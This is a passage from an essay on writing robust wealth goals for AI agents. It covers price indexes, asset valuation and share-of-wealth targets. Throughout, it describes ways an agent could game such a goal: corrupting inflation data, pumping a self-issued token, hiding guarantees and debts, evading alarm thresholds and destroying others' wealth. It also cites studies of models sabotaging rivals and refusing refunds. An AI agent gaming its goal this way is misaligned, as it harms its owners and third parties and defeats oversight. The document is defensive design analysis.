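The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2024. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina* reported that Argentina had 45 days to pay or lose $334 million it had already handed over. It did not pay the rest. By March 2026 it owed about €1.6 billion, including interest, according to the *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by the investors' law firm, Quinn Emanuel. The investors have asked American courts to recognise the judgment so that they can pursue Argentine assets there, as Campos reported for Reuters.

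In July 2026 Argentina's economy minister was still calling the case a legal problem rather than something the government had to finance. The analyst Sebastián Maril replied that a final judgment that can no longer be appealed is a debt (interview in Noticias y Protagonistas, *Sebastián Maril*, 2026).

A second dispute concerns the data for later years. In June 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to publish GDP in 1993 prices for 2014 onwards, using a method as close as possible to the one INDEC had used from 2006 to 2012. INDEC has published figures, but Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) alleges that they don't comply with the order. In the new series, GDP for 2013 is 429.2 billion pesos, 12.6% below the court's figure. Compared with INDEC's original figure for 2012, this would mean that the economy shrank by 8.35% in 2013, but Argentina has never claimed that there was such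 a recession.

The lower starting point could greatly affect payments, because the securities pay nothing in a year when GDP is below the benchmark, however fast GDP grows. The investors claim a further €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022. No court has ruled on that claim, and the investors' filing gives their side. Still, the 2013 discrepancy is hard to explain if the new method really was as close as possible to the old one.

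Argentina's clause protected the investors from a change of method, but it depended on a data series that only Argentina could produce and had no other reason to continue. A firm would repeat this mistake if it deflated its wealth by a price index that the agent's own subsidiary compiled.

### The month without an American index

The US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not send out its price collectors, and it could not collect most of the missing prices afterwards, so it published no overall CPI for October.

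The US Treasury owes payments on inflation-linked bonds that depend on every month's index. Its regulations already said what to do. If the Bureau does not publish a month's CPI by the end of the following month, the Treasury takes the last published index and assumes that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the previous twelve months:

October 2025 = September 2025 × (September 2025 / September 2024)^(1/12)

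The September figures were 324.800 and 315.301, so the Treasury used 324.800 × 1.00248 = 325.604. It will not replace that number, even if a better estimate appears.

The number the Treasury used for October was probably a little too high. When the Bureau resumed publication, its index for November was 324.122, below the September level. The midpoint between September and November is about 324.46, 0.35% below the Treasury's number. November's index was itself probably too low, because the Bureau had carried old prices forward to fill the October gap, which for rents amounted to assuming no increase.

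The Treasury applies the index with a lag of about three months, so the principal repaid on a bond that matured on January 15, 2026 depended partly on the October number. Holders received about 0.2% more principal, or roughly $1.90 for every $1,000, than they would have if the Treasury had used the halfway figure.

This case caused far less trouble than Argentina's, although the debtor and the statistical agency again belonged to the same government. The fallback used only numbers the Bureau had already published, so anyone with a calculator could check it, and nobody had to decide anything after the shutdown began.

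If the Bureau discontinues the CPI, or alters it fundamentally in a way that harms investors, the Treasury chooses a substitute after consulting the Bureau. The Treasury would then be choosing the index that determines how much it owes, though it has a stated duty to find an appropriate one.

The British government's inflation-linked bonds follow the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than the country's newer consumer price indexes. From 2030 the statistics office will calculate the Retail Prices Index by the methods of one of those newer indexes but keep its name. Bondholders will receive no compensation, and pension funds that challenged the decision in court lost in 2022. The change improves a flawed index, but it also lowers what the government expects to pay.

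The firm's clause has no rule for a missing month. It divides one twelve-month average of the CPI by another, and October 2025, the missing month, falls in the base period of any goal that began between November 2025 and October 2026. An error of 0.35% in one month changes the average by only 0.03%. But without a rule set in advance, an agent just short of its target has a reason to argue for whichever treatment of the gap puts it over.

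### Making false data expensive

LIBOR, an interest rate that once determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of contracts, failed because banks could submit false data without losing money. Each bank on a panel estimated what it would have to pay to borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. The estimates did not have to match any actual loan, so a bank that stood to profit from a different rate could adjust its estimate accordingly. Discarding extreme values did not prevent this, because moving one estimate out of the middle group brings another in, and several banks can coordinate their estimates. American and British regulators fined Barclays in 2012 and many other banks later.

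In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2021), Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak ask how an administrator should calculate a benchmark from the transactions of people who may profit by distorting it. A manipulator can trade at a false price, but loses money on the trade. The administrator chooses how much weight to give transactions of each size.

Suppose nine honest traders each sell 100 units at $100, and a manipulator sells 100 units at $50. If every trade counts equally, the benchmark is $95. But the manipulator can lower it to about $54 at no extra cost by splitting the sale into 100 trades of one unit each. If trades count in proportion to their size, the benchmark stays at $95 however the manipulator divides the sale.

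Duffie and Dworczak prove that when the administrator can't detect or prevent this splitting, the volume-weighted average is the best linear unbiased estimate of the true value, meaning the best among weighted averages of the prices that are right on average when there is no manipulation. It loses some accuracy in normal times because one large sale at an odd price can outweigh many small ones.

Their result applies to markets for a single asset, but the idea also applies to a basket of goods. An index built from what customers paid, weighted by how much they spent, is expensive to distort. An index built from advertised prices is much cheaper to distort, because an agent could set up an online shop, list goods at a tenth of the usual price and mark them all out of stock. The online indexes that revealed that Argentina was understating inflation avoided this problem by using prices from large,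 established retailers.

### Several sources and a median

A firm could also use more than one index. Suppose three independent indexes of the rise in prices over ten years would stand at 1.46, 1.49 and 1.52 without tampering, and the agent finishes with $100 million. The agent can force any index it controls down to 1.10.

| Measures under the agent's control | Real wealth using the average | Real wealth using the median |
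|---|---|---|
| None | $67.1 million | $67.1 million |
| One (the 1.49) | $73.5 million | $68.5 million |
| Two (the 1.49 and the 1.52) | $82.0 million | $90.9 million |

An agent that falsifies one of three price measures can move the median only as far as the next genuine one, but an agent that falsifies two can set the median to any value it chooses. In that case, the firm would have done better with the average.

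The median is a little less accurate than the average when everyone is honest. If the three measures have independent, normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is about 16% larger.

Because the agent gains only from a low P, the firm could instead use the highest of the three measures, so the agent would have to corrupt all three to lower P. Using the highest makes P too high on average, by about 0.85 times the typical error of one measure. If that error is 2%, a real target becomes about 1.7% harder to reach, which most owners would accept. The greater danger is that one measure that is far too high could put the target out of reach, and an agent that can no longer succeed honestly may start to gamble.

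There are fewer independent sources of price data than there seem to be. The chained CPI and the consumer spending price index that the Federal Reserve watches both take most of their prices from the same Bureau data as the ordinary CPI, so somebody who corrupted those data would corrupt all three. Private online indexes use separately collected prices but mostly cover goods, while Americans spend more on services and housing. If an agent's goal used the median of the CPI and two online indexes, the median would usually be one of the online figures, even though only the CPI includes rent properly.

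For an American firm, the online index is therefore more useful as an alarm. The firm would keep the CPI as its deflator, compare it with an online index for the goods that both cover, and investigate if the two differed by more than 3 percentage points in a year. In Argentina, where the gap was around 15 points, this check would have raised the alarm in the first year. It would occasionally raise a false alarm, and it would miss errors of less than 3 points in the official index.

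An agent that knew the threshold could stay just below it. If it lowered measured inflation by 2.9 points every year for ten years, P would end up about 25% too low and measured real wealth a third too high. The alarm should therefore also respond to the total gap since the start.

An American firm has some reason to go to this trouble. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner after a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. Argentina's troubles also began when the government removed an official whose numbers it disliked. But the American dismissal isn't evidence that anyone has falsified the CPI, which many career staff help compile.

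### A fallback with a limit

A fallback rule like the Treasury's works well for a month but would work badly for a year in which inflation changed, because it assumes that past inflation continues. Suppose prices had been rising by 3% a year when publication stopped, and then rose by 50% over the next twelve months. The rule would put P at 1.03 times its last value instead of 1.50, and measured real wealth would be 46% too high. An agent that expected high inflation would gain from shutting the agency down, so the firm should limit how long the rule can run.

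If the Bureau replaces the CPI, the firm has to join the new index to the old one. In Popplewell's example, one GDP series is 1.8 times another in one year and 1.9 times it in the next, so joining them in the second year rather than the first would change every later figure by 5.6%. Price indexes have the same problem on a smaller scale. Averaging the ratio over twelve months of overlap makes the choice of date matter less.

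The firm could add this to its clause:

> If the Bureau has not published a month's index by the end of the following month, the firm will estimate it from the last published index, assuming the average monthly rise of the twelve months before that, and will not revise the estimate. If the index is missing for six months in a row, or the firm's auditor finds it false, P will be the median of three other measures, which the firm names before the agent starts. If a new official index replaces the old one, the auditor will link the two using their average ratio over twelve months in which both exist. The agent may not own, pay, advise or contact anyone who collects or publishes these figures, or influence when a change of method takes effect.

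An agent with influence over several sources can still defeat this. If it tampers with the data that large retailers supply, it could distort both the online indexes and any official index that uses those data. If it influenced a government, it could have the statisticians replaced and their critics fined, as happened in Argentina. It would also pass every test if it lowered actual prices with a subsidy, since all the measures would correctly show the lower prices.

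An agent could also target the auditor who declares the index false. The auditor needs access to independent prices and a fee that doesn't depend on the agent's success. A price source abroad helps against a government, and helped a great deal in Argentina's case. It protects less against an AI agent, which can reach a computer in another country as easily as one nearby.

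## Valuing what the agent owns

The firm's clause defines P in detail but describes W only as "total wealth in current US dollars". An agent that can choose or change the price of what it owns can meet its target without altering the index.

### One price for a million tokens

A holding's marked value is its quantity multiplied by the latest market price. This measure works well for a hundred shares in a large company, because the owner could sell them all at close to that price, but it works badly when the holding is large compared with the number of people who want to buy.

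Suppose an agent holds a million digital tokens, and the last one to change hands went for $100. The marked value is $100 million. But the keenest buyers buy first, so suppose that each token sold lowers the price of the next by 0.01%. Selling Q tokens then brings in

100 × (1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999² + … + 0.9999^(Q−1)) = $1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999^Q)

| Tokens held | Marked value | Proceeds from selling them all |
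|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $632,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 million | just under $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | just under $1 million |

An agent can also create the market price used to value its assets. Suppose it issues a token, keeps a million and gives another 100,000 to the public, who trade them at $1. It then buys tokens back with the firm's $10 million, and each token it buys raises the price by 0.01%. Once it has spent $860,000, the market price is $87, and its tokens and remaining cash are valued at $100 million.

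Adjusting for inflation barely hinders the agent. With P at 1.49, the agent needs $149 million to meet the target in real terms, so it has to push the price to $134. This costs $1.33 million, which is $470,000 more than cheating would cost without the adjustment. If the agent then sold its tokens, it would get at most $1.34 million for them, and the firm would be back to about $10 million.

An agent with a large holding of something that few people trade can raise the marked value of that holding far more cheaply than it can lower P by subsidising a broad basket.

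### Mango Markets

An owner can also turn a marked value into real money by borrowing against it. Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run largely by software, let users borrow against their holdings. The CFTC (2023), which regulates American futures markets, sued the trader Avraham Eisenberg over what he did there on October 11, 2022.

Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts. According to *Avraham Eisenberg*, a notice from the SEC, the American securities regulator, one account sold the other a large number of perpetual futures. The value of these contracts followed the price of MNGO, the Mango exchange's own token, which was thinly traded. He then rapidly bought MNGO on the three exchanges from which Mango's software took the token's price, and that price rose more than 13-fold within 30 minutes.

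The account that had bought the futures now showed an enormous gain. Eisenberg used the gain as collateral to withdraw over $110 million, most of what other users had deposited. But his two accounts together had gained nothing on the futures, since one lost whatever the other gained, so a lender who counted both accounts would have found no profit to lend against.

He later returned about $67 million, on condition that Mango did not pursue a criminal investigation, and kept about $47 million.

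A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. The judge found insufficient evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. The platform valued the collateral automatically and had no terms of service requiring borrowers to repay.

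Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the word "borrow" itself implies an intention to repay (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). They also pointed to instructions in Mango's user guide that borrowers pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan.

The judge's reasoning is a warning to anyone wording a goal, even if the prosecutors are right about the law. A rule that forbids the agent to lie about its wealth would not clearly cover this case, because the agent really pays the prices at which it buys tokens, and the formula then uses those prices to calculate a higher value for its holdings.

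### A hundred barrels and a million vouchers

The oil vouchers from the 2008 argument about AI and wealth inflate W without anyone changing a price. A bank with 100 barrels of oil issues a million vouchers, each redeemable for one barrel on demand. Oil costs $70 a barrel, and the agent holds all the vouchers.

Let v(n) be the number of barrels that somebody gets by presenting n vouchers together. The bank pays until the oil runs out, so

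v(n) = min(n, 100)

Valued on its own, each voucher is worth v(1) = 1 barrel, so a million vouchers add up to a million barrels, or $70 million. But a million vouchers redeemed together are worth v(1,000,000) = 100 barrels, or $7,000.

The sum is wrong because each of the million vouchers was valued as if the others would stay unredeemed. An auditor who redeemed 50 vouchers at random would receive 50 barrels and might well approve the accounts. The auditor would discover the problem only at the 101st voucher, or never if they returned the oil after each test.

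If the agent also owns the bank, the solution is to treat the two as one, which accountants call consolidation. Each voucher is an asset of the agent and a debt of the bank, so together they have 100 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 100 barrels. Consolidation would also have cancelled out the futures in Eisenberg's two accounts. But it requires knowing who controls the bank, which an agent could hide by putting the bank in somebody else's name.

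Ordinary banks also owe their depositors more than they keep in the vault, but they have loans and bonds to cover the difference. A deposit is therefore usually worth its face value, even though the bank could not pay everybody at once. The oil bank has no such assets. To value a claim, one has to consider all the assets that back it and everybody else who has the same claim.

### The same income at a higher price

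The price of an asset can be genuine, and the market for it deep, and the gain in wealth may still be doubtful. An asset that pays a fixed income for ever is worth

value = income / r

where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. At 5%, an income of $100 a year is worth $2,000. If the rate falls to 2.5%, it is worth $4,000. Suppose consumer prices have stayed the same. P has not moved, so measured real wealth has doubled, but the $100 still buys the groceries it bought before.

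If the firm put its $10 million into land that earned $500,000 a year in rent, a fall in the discount rate from 5% to 0.5% would make the land worth $100 million, but few agents could cause such a fall. An agent can have much more influence over the valuation of an asset that has no market price, such as a private company, because somebody has to choose the discount rate. If that person also expects the income to grow at a rate g, the formula becomes income / (r − g). At a discount rate of 5%, the $100 income is worth $2,000 with no growth, $10,000 with 4% growth and $100,000 with 4.9% growth.

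In 1973 the economists Armen Alchian and Benjamin Klein argued that the price index is at fault in such cases. *Asset Prices in the Measurement of Inflation* (Bryan, Cecchetti and O'Sullivan, 2002) explains their argument. People use money to provide for the future as well as to buy things now, so a full measure of what money can buy would include today's price of future consumption. Future goods and services, such as a haircut in 2050, are generally not sold today, but shares, bonds and houses are claims on future income, so Alchian and Klein proposed using their prices instead. On this view, the fall in the discount rate has made a future income of $100 a year twice as expensive, so P should rise.

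The size of the correction depends on the weight given to assets. Bryan and colleagues take a person who consumes the same amount every year and discounts the future at about 3% a year. This year's consumption is then about 3% of the discounted total, so asset prices get a weight of 97%. In the example, P rises to 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 2 = 1.97, so the $4,000 is worth $2,030 in real terms and almost all of the gain disappears.

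That weight is also the main objection to the method. *What Weight Should Be Given to Asset Prices*, by the economist Charles Goodhart, calls it excessive for such unstable prices. Asset prices also change for reasons unrelated to inflation. A share may rise because the company will earn more, so its buyer gets more future consumption for the higher price.

Using the method in an agent's wealth goal could be disastrous. Suppose the agent keeps the firm's $10 million in cash and asset prices halve. P falls to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515, so the cash counts as $19.4 million. The agent would have a strong reason to hope for a crash, or to help cause one.

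Economists have tried milder versions of this idea. Bryan and colleagues weighted each price by how well it reveals the trend common to all prices. When they split consumer prices into nine groups, their method gave houses, shares and bonds a combined weight of about 4.5%. They concluded that leaving assets out had understated American inflation by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Reis (2005), in *A Dynamic Measure of Inflation*, also includes asset prices, in an index that responds more to lasting shocks. *Are We Measuring Inflation Incorrectly?* repeats Alchian and Klein's test with modern methods and supports their claim that ordinary indexes miss information. However, it is about short-run monetary policy, which is very different from scoring an agent after ten years.

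*Sufficient Statistics for Measuring Forward-Looking Welfare* (Baqaee, Burstein and Koike-Mori, 2024) infers the price of future consumption from how people save, without using asset prices. It starts with households that face no large risks of their own, such as losing a job. If these households begin to spend more of their wealth now, but not because they have become richer, future consumption has probably become cheaper, so they need to save less for it. Using American survey data, the paper finds that ordinary indexes overstated the rise in the cost of living over a lifetime.

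One study finds that the ordinary index was too low, and another finds that it was too high. They cover different periods and measure somewhat different things, so both could be right. But a firm can't write a correction into a goal when economists haven't settled whether the correction should be positive or negative.

### Who gains when asset prices rise

A firm can get further by asking what it will do with the asset. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, studied who benefits when asset prices rise but the income from the assets does not. Their basic formula is

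welfare gain = the sum over all years t of R^(−t) × sales in year t × price deviation in year t

Here R^(−t) discounts later years, sales are net of purchases, and the price deviation is the difference between the price and what it would otherwise have been. The formula does not include the quantity a person holds.

Suppose three people each own twenty of the $100 incomes when the price of each income rises from $2,000 to $4,000. Each person is $40,000 richer on paper. The first sells five and gains $10,000. The second keeps all twenty and gains nothing, because the higher price comes with a lower return from then on. The third was about to buy five more and loses $10,000.

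Fagereng and colleagues applied the formula to records of financial transactions in Norway from 1994 to 2019, when house prices there grew much faster than rents. Nearly everybody's holdings gained value, by an average of 16.4% of total wealth (which includes future earnings), but the average welfare gain was 0.0%. Individual welfare results ranged from a 30% loss at the 1st percentile to a 27% gain at the 99th. Young people lost on average because they still had houses to buy.

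The basic formula holds for small price changes and for people who can borrow freely. Versions without those assumptions change the sizes of the gains and losses but not the overall pattern. In one of them, a higher price can help even an owner who never sells, because the asset is worth more as collateral for a loan.

W should include a rise in asset prices if the firm plans to sell everything at the end of the ten years and spend the money, because the rise is then a real gain. If the firm plans to keep the land and live off the rent, the rise is worth nothing to it, and a goal that counts the rise will reward the agent for luck.

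### Debts and promises

An agent with $10 million could borrow $90 million, keep it in the bank and report wealth of $100 million. A sensible measure of wealth subtracts the loan. Other obligations are easier to miss because they have no fixed amount or are not yet due.

Guarantees are the worst of these. Suppose a firm has $10 million in cash, and its agent accepts a $2 million fee for promising to repay somebody else's $10 million loan if the borrower fails. The borrower has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the lender would recover nothing from it. The firm's cash rises immediately to $12 million, so the agent reports a $2 million gain. But the promise has an expected cost of $3 million, which makes the firm worth $9 million, $1 million less than before.

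Guaranteeing a loan for a fee also suits an agent that is behind on a threshold goal. There is a 70% chance that the borrower pays, in which case the agent keeps the fee and owes nothing. If the loan falls due after the agent's wealth is last measured, the agent meets its goal whether or not the borrower pays.

An agent can get a similar effect by taking customers' money for goods it will deliver later, paying suppliers after the due date, or refusing refunds it owes, as the agents in the Harvard vending study did. It can also move a debt into a company it controls but the firm doesn't own. A missing debt is harder to find than a false asset, because an auditor can ask to see the asset but has to guess who the creditors might be.

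### Comparing the remedies

| Method | What it corrects | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Count only cash from actual sales | Marked values, optimistic valuations | Borrow the cash, or lend a buyer the money to pay a high price |
| Average the price over a period | Short spikes | Keep the price up for the whole period |
| Liquidation value (what a sale of everything would bring) | Holdings too large to sell, vouchers | Argue for generous assumptions about the sale |
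| Count income instead of wealth | Changes in the discount rate | Skip maintenance, or bring next year's sales forward |
| Outside audit | Hidden debts, sales to friends | Hide them from the auditor too |

Averaging is attractive because two sides can agree on it in advance. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, it issued GDP-linked securities like Argentina's, with an option to buy them back at a market-based price. When Greece used the option, some investors disputed the price. Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Greece, reports in *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026) that the English High Court upheld a price of €252.28 per 1,000 securities. Greece had calculated it from bid and ask quotes on the Bank of Greece's electronic market over 30 trading days, as the terms required. The court rejected the investors' case for using other market sources.

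The trial between Greece and its investors took only two days because the terms named the source and the period. A firm can name both in its own terms. Given what happened with LIBOR, it should also prefer completed trades to quotes when there are enough trades.

A 30-day average protects against a brief price spike but not against a higher price that the agent can sustain. In the token example, an agent that spent the firm's entire $10 million on a one-day spike could push the price to about $1,000, but the 30-day average would be $34. All its tokens would then count for $37 million, well short of the target. The agent could instead raise the price to $134 and hold it there by buying from anybody who wanted to sell. At that point, the public would have about 51,000 tokens left, which would cost $6.8 million, and the agent would have $8.7 million. It could afford to buy them all, so it could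 keep the price at $134 for as long as the firm likes and report $149 million.

Liquidation value defeats that plan, since nobody is left to buy the tokens, but it depends heavily on how long the sale takes. A million tokens at $100 bring in just under $1 million if the agent sells them all at once. If it sells 10,000 a day and the price recovers every night, they bring in $632,000 a day for 100 days, or $63 million. Both figures are liquidation values, so the goal has to state the sale period, and somebody other than the agent has to judge how fast the price would recover.

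Measuring wealth by income avoids the discount rate. At a return of 5%, a target of $100 million corresponds to an income of $5 million a year, and a fall in interest rates doesn't raise existing rents. But income is a poor measure of the value of a young company that reinvests everything, and an agent can raise its income for a year or two by neglecting maintenance on its buildings. Averaging income over several years and deducting the cost of upkeep helps with the second problem.

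Waiting for cash is the strictest of these methods. It also forces the agent to sell good businesses by the deadline, with the taxes and discounts that go with a hurried sale. For most firms an estimate of liquidation value, made by an auditor, is a better compromise:

> Total wealth is the firm's cash, plus what its other assets would bring if it sold them all within ninety days to buyers that neither the firm nor the agent controls or finances, minus everything the firm owes. The firm's auditor makes the estimate and may not assume a price above the average of the last thirty trading days. The firm and everything the agent controls count as one entity, so their claims on each other are excluded. Guarantees and similar promises count as debts at their expected cost, or in full if the auditor cannot estimate it. A year later, the auditor will correct the figure to include any debt that existed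 on the last day but was left out of the first count.

Under this clause, the agent that bought up its own token would report $1.8 million in cash and very little else.

Under the ninety-day clause, the agent will favour listed shares and bonds even when assets that take longer to sell would serve the firm better, because a private company or a piece of land may sell for far less in ninety days than in a year. The discount rate also still affects the valuation, since land really does sell for more when interest rates are low. A firm that intends to keep its land should set the agent a target for inflation-adjusted rent after upkeep.

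## Using a share, a good or an hour of labour as the unit

Much of the wording the firm has added so far protects the price index P. The firm could drop P by measuring its wealth as a share of all wealth, a quantity of physical goods, or the number of hours of work it could pay for. Printing dollars distorts these measures much less, but each gives the agent a new way to succeed without making the firm richer.

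### A share of all wealth

Let W be the firm's wealth and O the wealth of everybody else, both at today's prices:

share = W / (W + O)

The share stays the same if every price doubles and both W and O double with it, or if a redenomination removes six zeros from both. An agent that gets new dollars issued to it raises its share, but only at other people's expense.

Inflation cancels out only if both figures use prices from the same date. Suppose a goal divides wealth on December 31 by the world's output over the whole year, and prices double at a steady rate during that year. The wealth is measured at year-end prices, but most of the output is measured at the lower prices of earlier months, so the result is 39% too high.

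A share has a more serious defect, which shows up if the agent starts with 1 unit of wealth out of 100.

| What happens | Agent's wealth | Everybody else's | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The agent doubles its own wealth | 2 | 99 | 1.98% |
| The agent halves everybody else's | 1 | 49.5 | 1.98% |
| The agent loses half, and everybody else loses three quarters | 0.5 | 24.75 | 1.98% |

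Suppose an agent's goal is to increase its owner's share of the world's wealth, and the owner holds 1 of the world's 100 units. The agent is indifferent between creating one new unit for its owner and destroying 49.5 units held by other people, because both raise the owner's share to about 2%. It would even accept a disaster that halved its owner's wealth, provided that other people lost a larger fraction of theirs.

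The incentive to destroy other people's wealth depends on the agent's size. To raise its share as much as earning one dollar would, the agent has to destroy about O / W dollars of other people's wealth. That is $99 for an agent with a 1% share. For a firm with $10 million, it is about $50 million, because the world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, and honest work will usually be easier. But some kinds of damage cost the agent very little. An agent that moved into cash and then set off a market crash could raise its share by a quarter if everybody else's wealth fell by a fifth. The incentive is also much stronger in a small market. A firm with a fifth of a town's vending sales gains as much share from destroying $4 of its rivals' sales as from making $1 more of its own.

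### Sabotage under relative pay

Companies run into the same problem when they pay employees by comparing them with one another. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus. Each can win by selling more or by deliberately losing the other's phone messages, and a bigger bonus increases the incentive to do either. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on such comparisons, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

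A narrower gap also weakens the incentive to work. In the laboratory experiment *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people put in more effort when the gap between the prizes was wider, but they sabotaged each other more. They did less damage when the experimenters openly called the act "sabotage". This is a reason to name forbidden acts in an agent's instructions, although telling agents "Don't cheat!" did not reliably stop them in CheatBench.

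Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) survey this research in *Sabotage in Contests* and note that saboteurs mostly target the ablest contestant. An agent that wants a larger share of the world's wealth would instead look for whoever is easiest to harm, including people who have never competed with the firm, because every dollar that anyone else owns reduces its share by the same amount.

Some language models already give up points to lower a rival's score. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose between ways of awarding points to themselves and another model. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. GPT-5-mini chose 4 points for itself and 2 for its rival over 5 for itself and 7 for its rival. Grok-3-mini mostly chose based on its own total, and Mistral-Small-3.2 cooperated throughout.

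These models are old now, and the prompts encouraged rivalry by including whether they were ahead or behind. But GPT-5-mini's choice is the right one under a share goal, since 4 points out of 6 is a larger share than 5 out of 12. A firm that sets such a goal is instructing even a model with no inclination towards this behaviour to adopt it.

### The Windfall Clause

A share works much better as the trigger for a payment. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax, with brackets set as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

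| Annual profits as a share of world output | Portion of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of its profits above 1%. The total would be 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. No company is close to this level. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of 1%.

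O'Keefe and colleagues chose percentages because a profit that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy, and AI could make the economy grow unusually fast. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version, says the purpose is to keep the focus on "relative windfall, not nominal profits".

Lawmakers do not always take this precaution. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would give the government half the shares of any AI company with annual receipts above $200 million. The bill would require officials to update its computing power threshold every year as training methods improve, but it does not adjust the receipts threshold for inflation. After ten years of inflation at the recent American rate, $200 million would be worth $134 million in today's money, so the law would apply to smaller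 and smaller companies.

The Windfall Clause gives a company no reason to shrink the world economy. Suppose the company whose profits equal 2% of world output somehow halves that output while keeping its own profits. Its profits are now 4% of the total, and its bill rises from 0.209% to 0.305% of the original output, so only the recipients of the money gain. An agent with a share goal would double its score by doing the same thing.

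However, the company would gain if somebody overstated the total. If the published figure were twice the true one, profits of 2% of the total would appear as 1%, and the bill would fall by more than 90%. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore rely on estimates from a designated body such as the World Bank. They concede that people could dispute the true figure, but think a contract could settle most of the ambiguity.

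A company can instead pledge a percentage of its own shares, which does not require measuring world output and which inflation does not reduce. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that in October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved.

### Measuring the total

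An agent's share can change a lot depending on how statisticians measure the total. To add up the output of different countries, they convert it into one currency, using either market exchange rates or rates that adjust for local prices. Adjusting for local prices makes measured world output more than one and a half times as large, which cuts any firm's share by over a third. Changes in method can also raise the total, as when Argentina's new GDP series in 2014 raised the country's measured output by about 27%. A similar change worldwide would reduce every share by 21%.

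The world's wealth is harder to measure than its output. Most houses and private companies have not been sold recently, so someone has to estimate their value. The firm already needed such estimates for its own assets, and with a share goal it needs them for everyone else's too. An agent could then raise its score by arguing for lower valuations of other people's property.

Economic growth also raises the purchasing power needed to reach a target set as a share of world wealth. If the world's real wealth grows by 3% a year, it will be 34% larger after ten years. To have ten times its original share, the firm would then need 13.4 times its original purchasing power. Some owners may want a target that rises with world wealth, but that is a different goal from being able to buy ten times as much.

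### Gold, grain and baskets

An agent told to acquire a tonne of gold can do it by printing money only if somebody accepts the money for the gold. The goal should count only gold the firm possesses, since an agent could issue vouchers for far more gold than exists.

Goods can hold their value much better than money, as Adam Smith showed in *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A law passed under Elizabeth I required colleges to set a third of the rent on their leases in grain. By Smith's time, that third brought in nearly twice as much as the two thirds set in money, so the money rents had lost almost three quarters of their value in grain.

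Gold or silver would not have protected the colleges, because the coins still contained nearly the same amount of silver but silver had become cheaper. Smith estimated that both metals lost about two thirds of their value in Europe after the discovery of rich mines in America. The 2008 proposal to measure an AI's wealth in grams of gold would have failed in the sixteenth century for the same reason.

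Grain had the opposite weakness. It held its value over centuries, but its price could double from one year to the next, for example from 25 to 50 shillings a quarter (a measure of volume). If a firm measures its wealth by the amount of grain it could buy, a good harvest that brings the price back to 25 shillings will double its measured wealth.

A collapse in a commodity's price inflates wealth measured in that commodity. On April 20, 2020, as storage tanks filled up, the main American oil futures contract fell below zero. When the price passed one cent a barrel on its way down, a firm with $10 million would have counted as owning a billion barrels, though nobody could have delivered that much oil at that price. A goal that counted only oil in the firm's own tanks would have been much safer.

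If the goal counts only goods in hand, such as gold, an agent meant to make money will end up accumulating gold instead. It may run a profitable business for years, but on the last day it will sell the firm's software, buildings and patents for whatever gold it can get. If it has no deadline and its goal is to hold as much gold as possible, it will eventually own most of the gold for sale and start mining ore too poor for an ordinary mine to use. It will do this at any expense it can pay, because it counts grams of gold rather than profit.

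A new production method could also make the target easy to reach. In the mid-1880s aluminium cost around $10 a pound. Ten years later, after the invention of a cheap way to extract it with electricity, it cost less than $1. A target of a million pounds of aluminium would have become more than ten times cheaper to reach, and a capable agent might make such an invention itself. The invention would be good for the world, but the firm would end up with metal worth far less than when it set the target.

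A basket of goods is a more stable unit than a single good. If one of twenty equally valued commodities in the basket loses 99% of its price, the price of the basket falls by only about 5%. In *Storage and Stability* (1937), the investor Benjamin Graham proposed basing a currency on such a basket. The government would pay a fixed sum of new money to anybody who delivered a standard bundle of raw materials, and would give the bundle back to anybody who returned the money.

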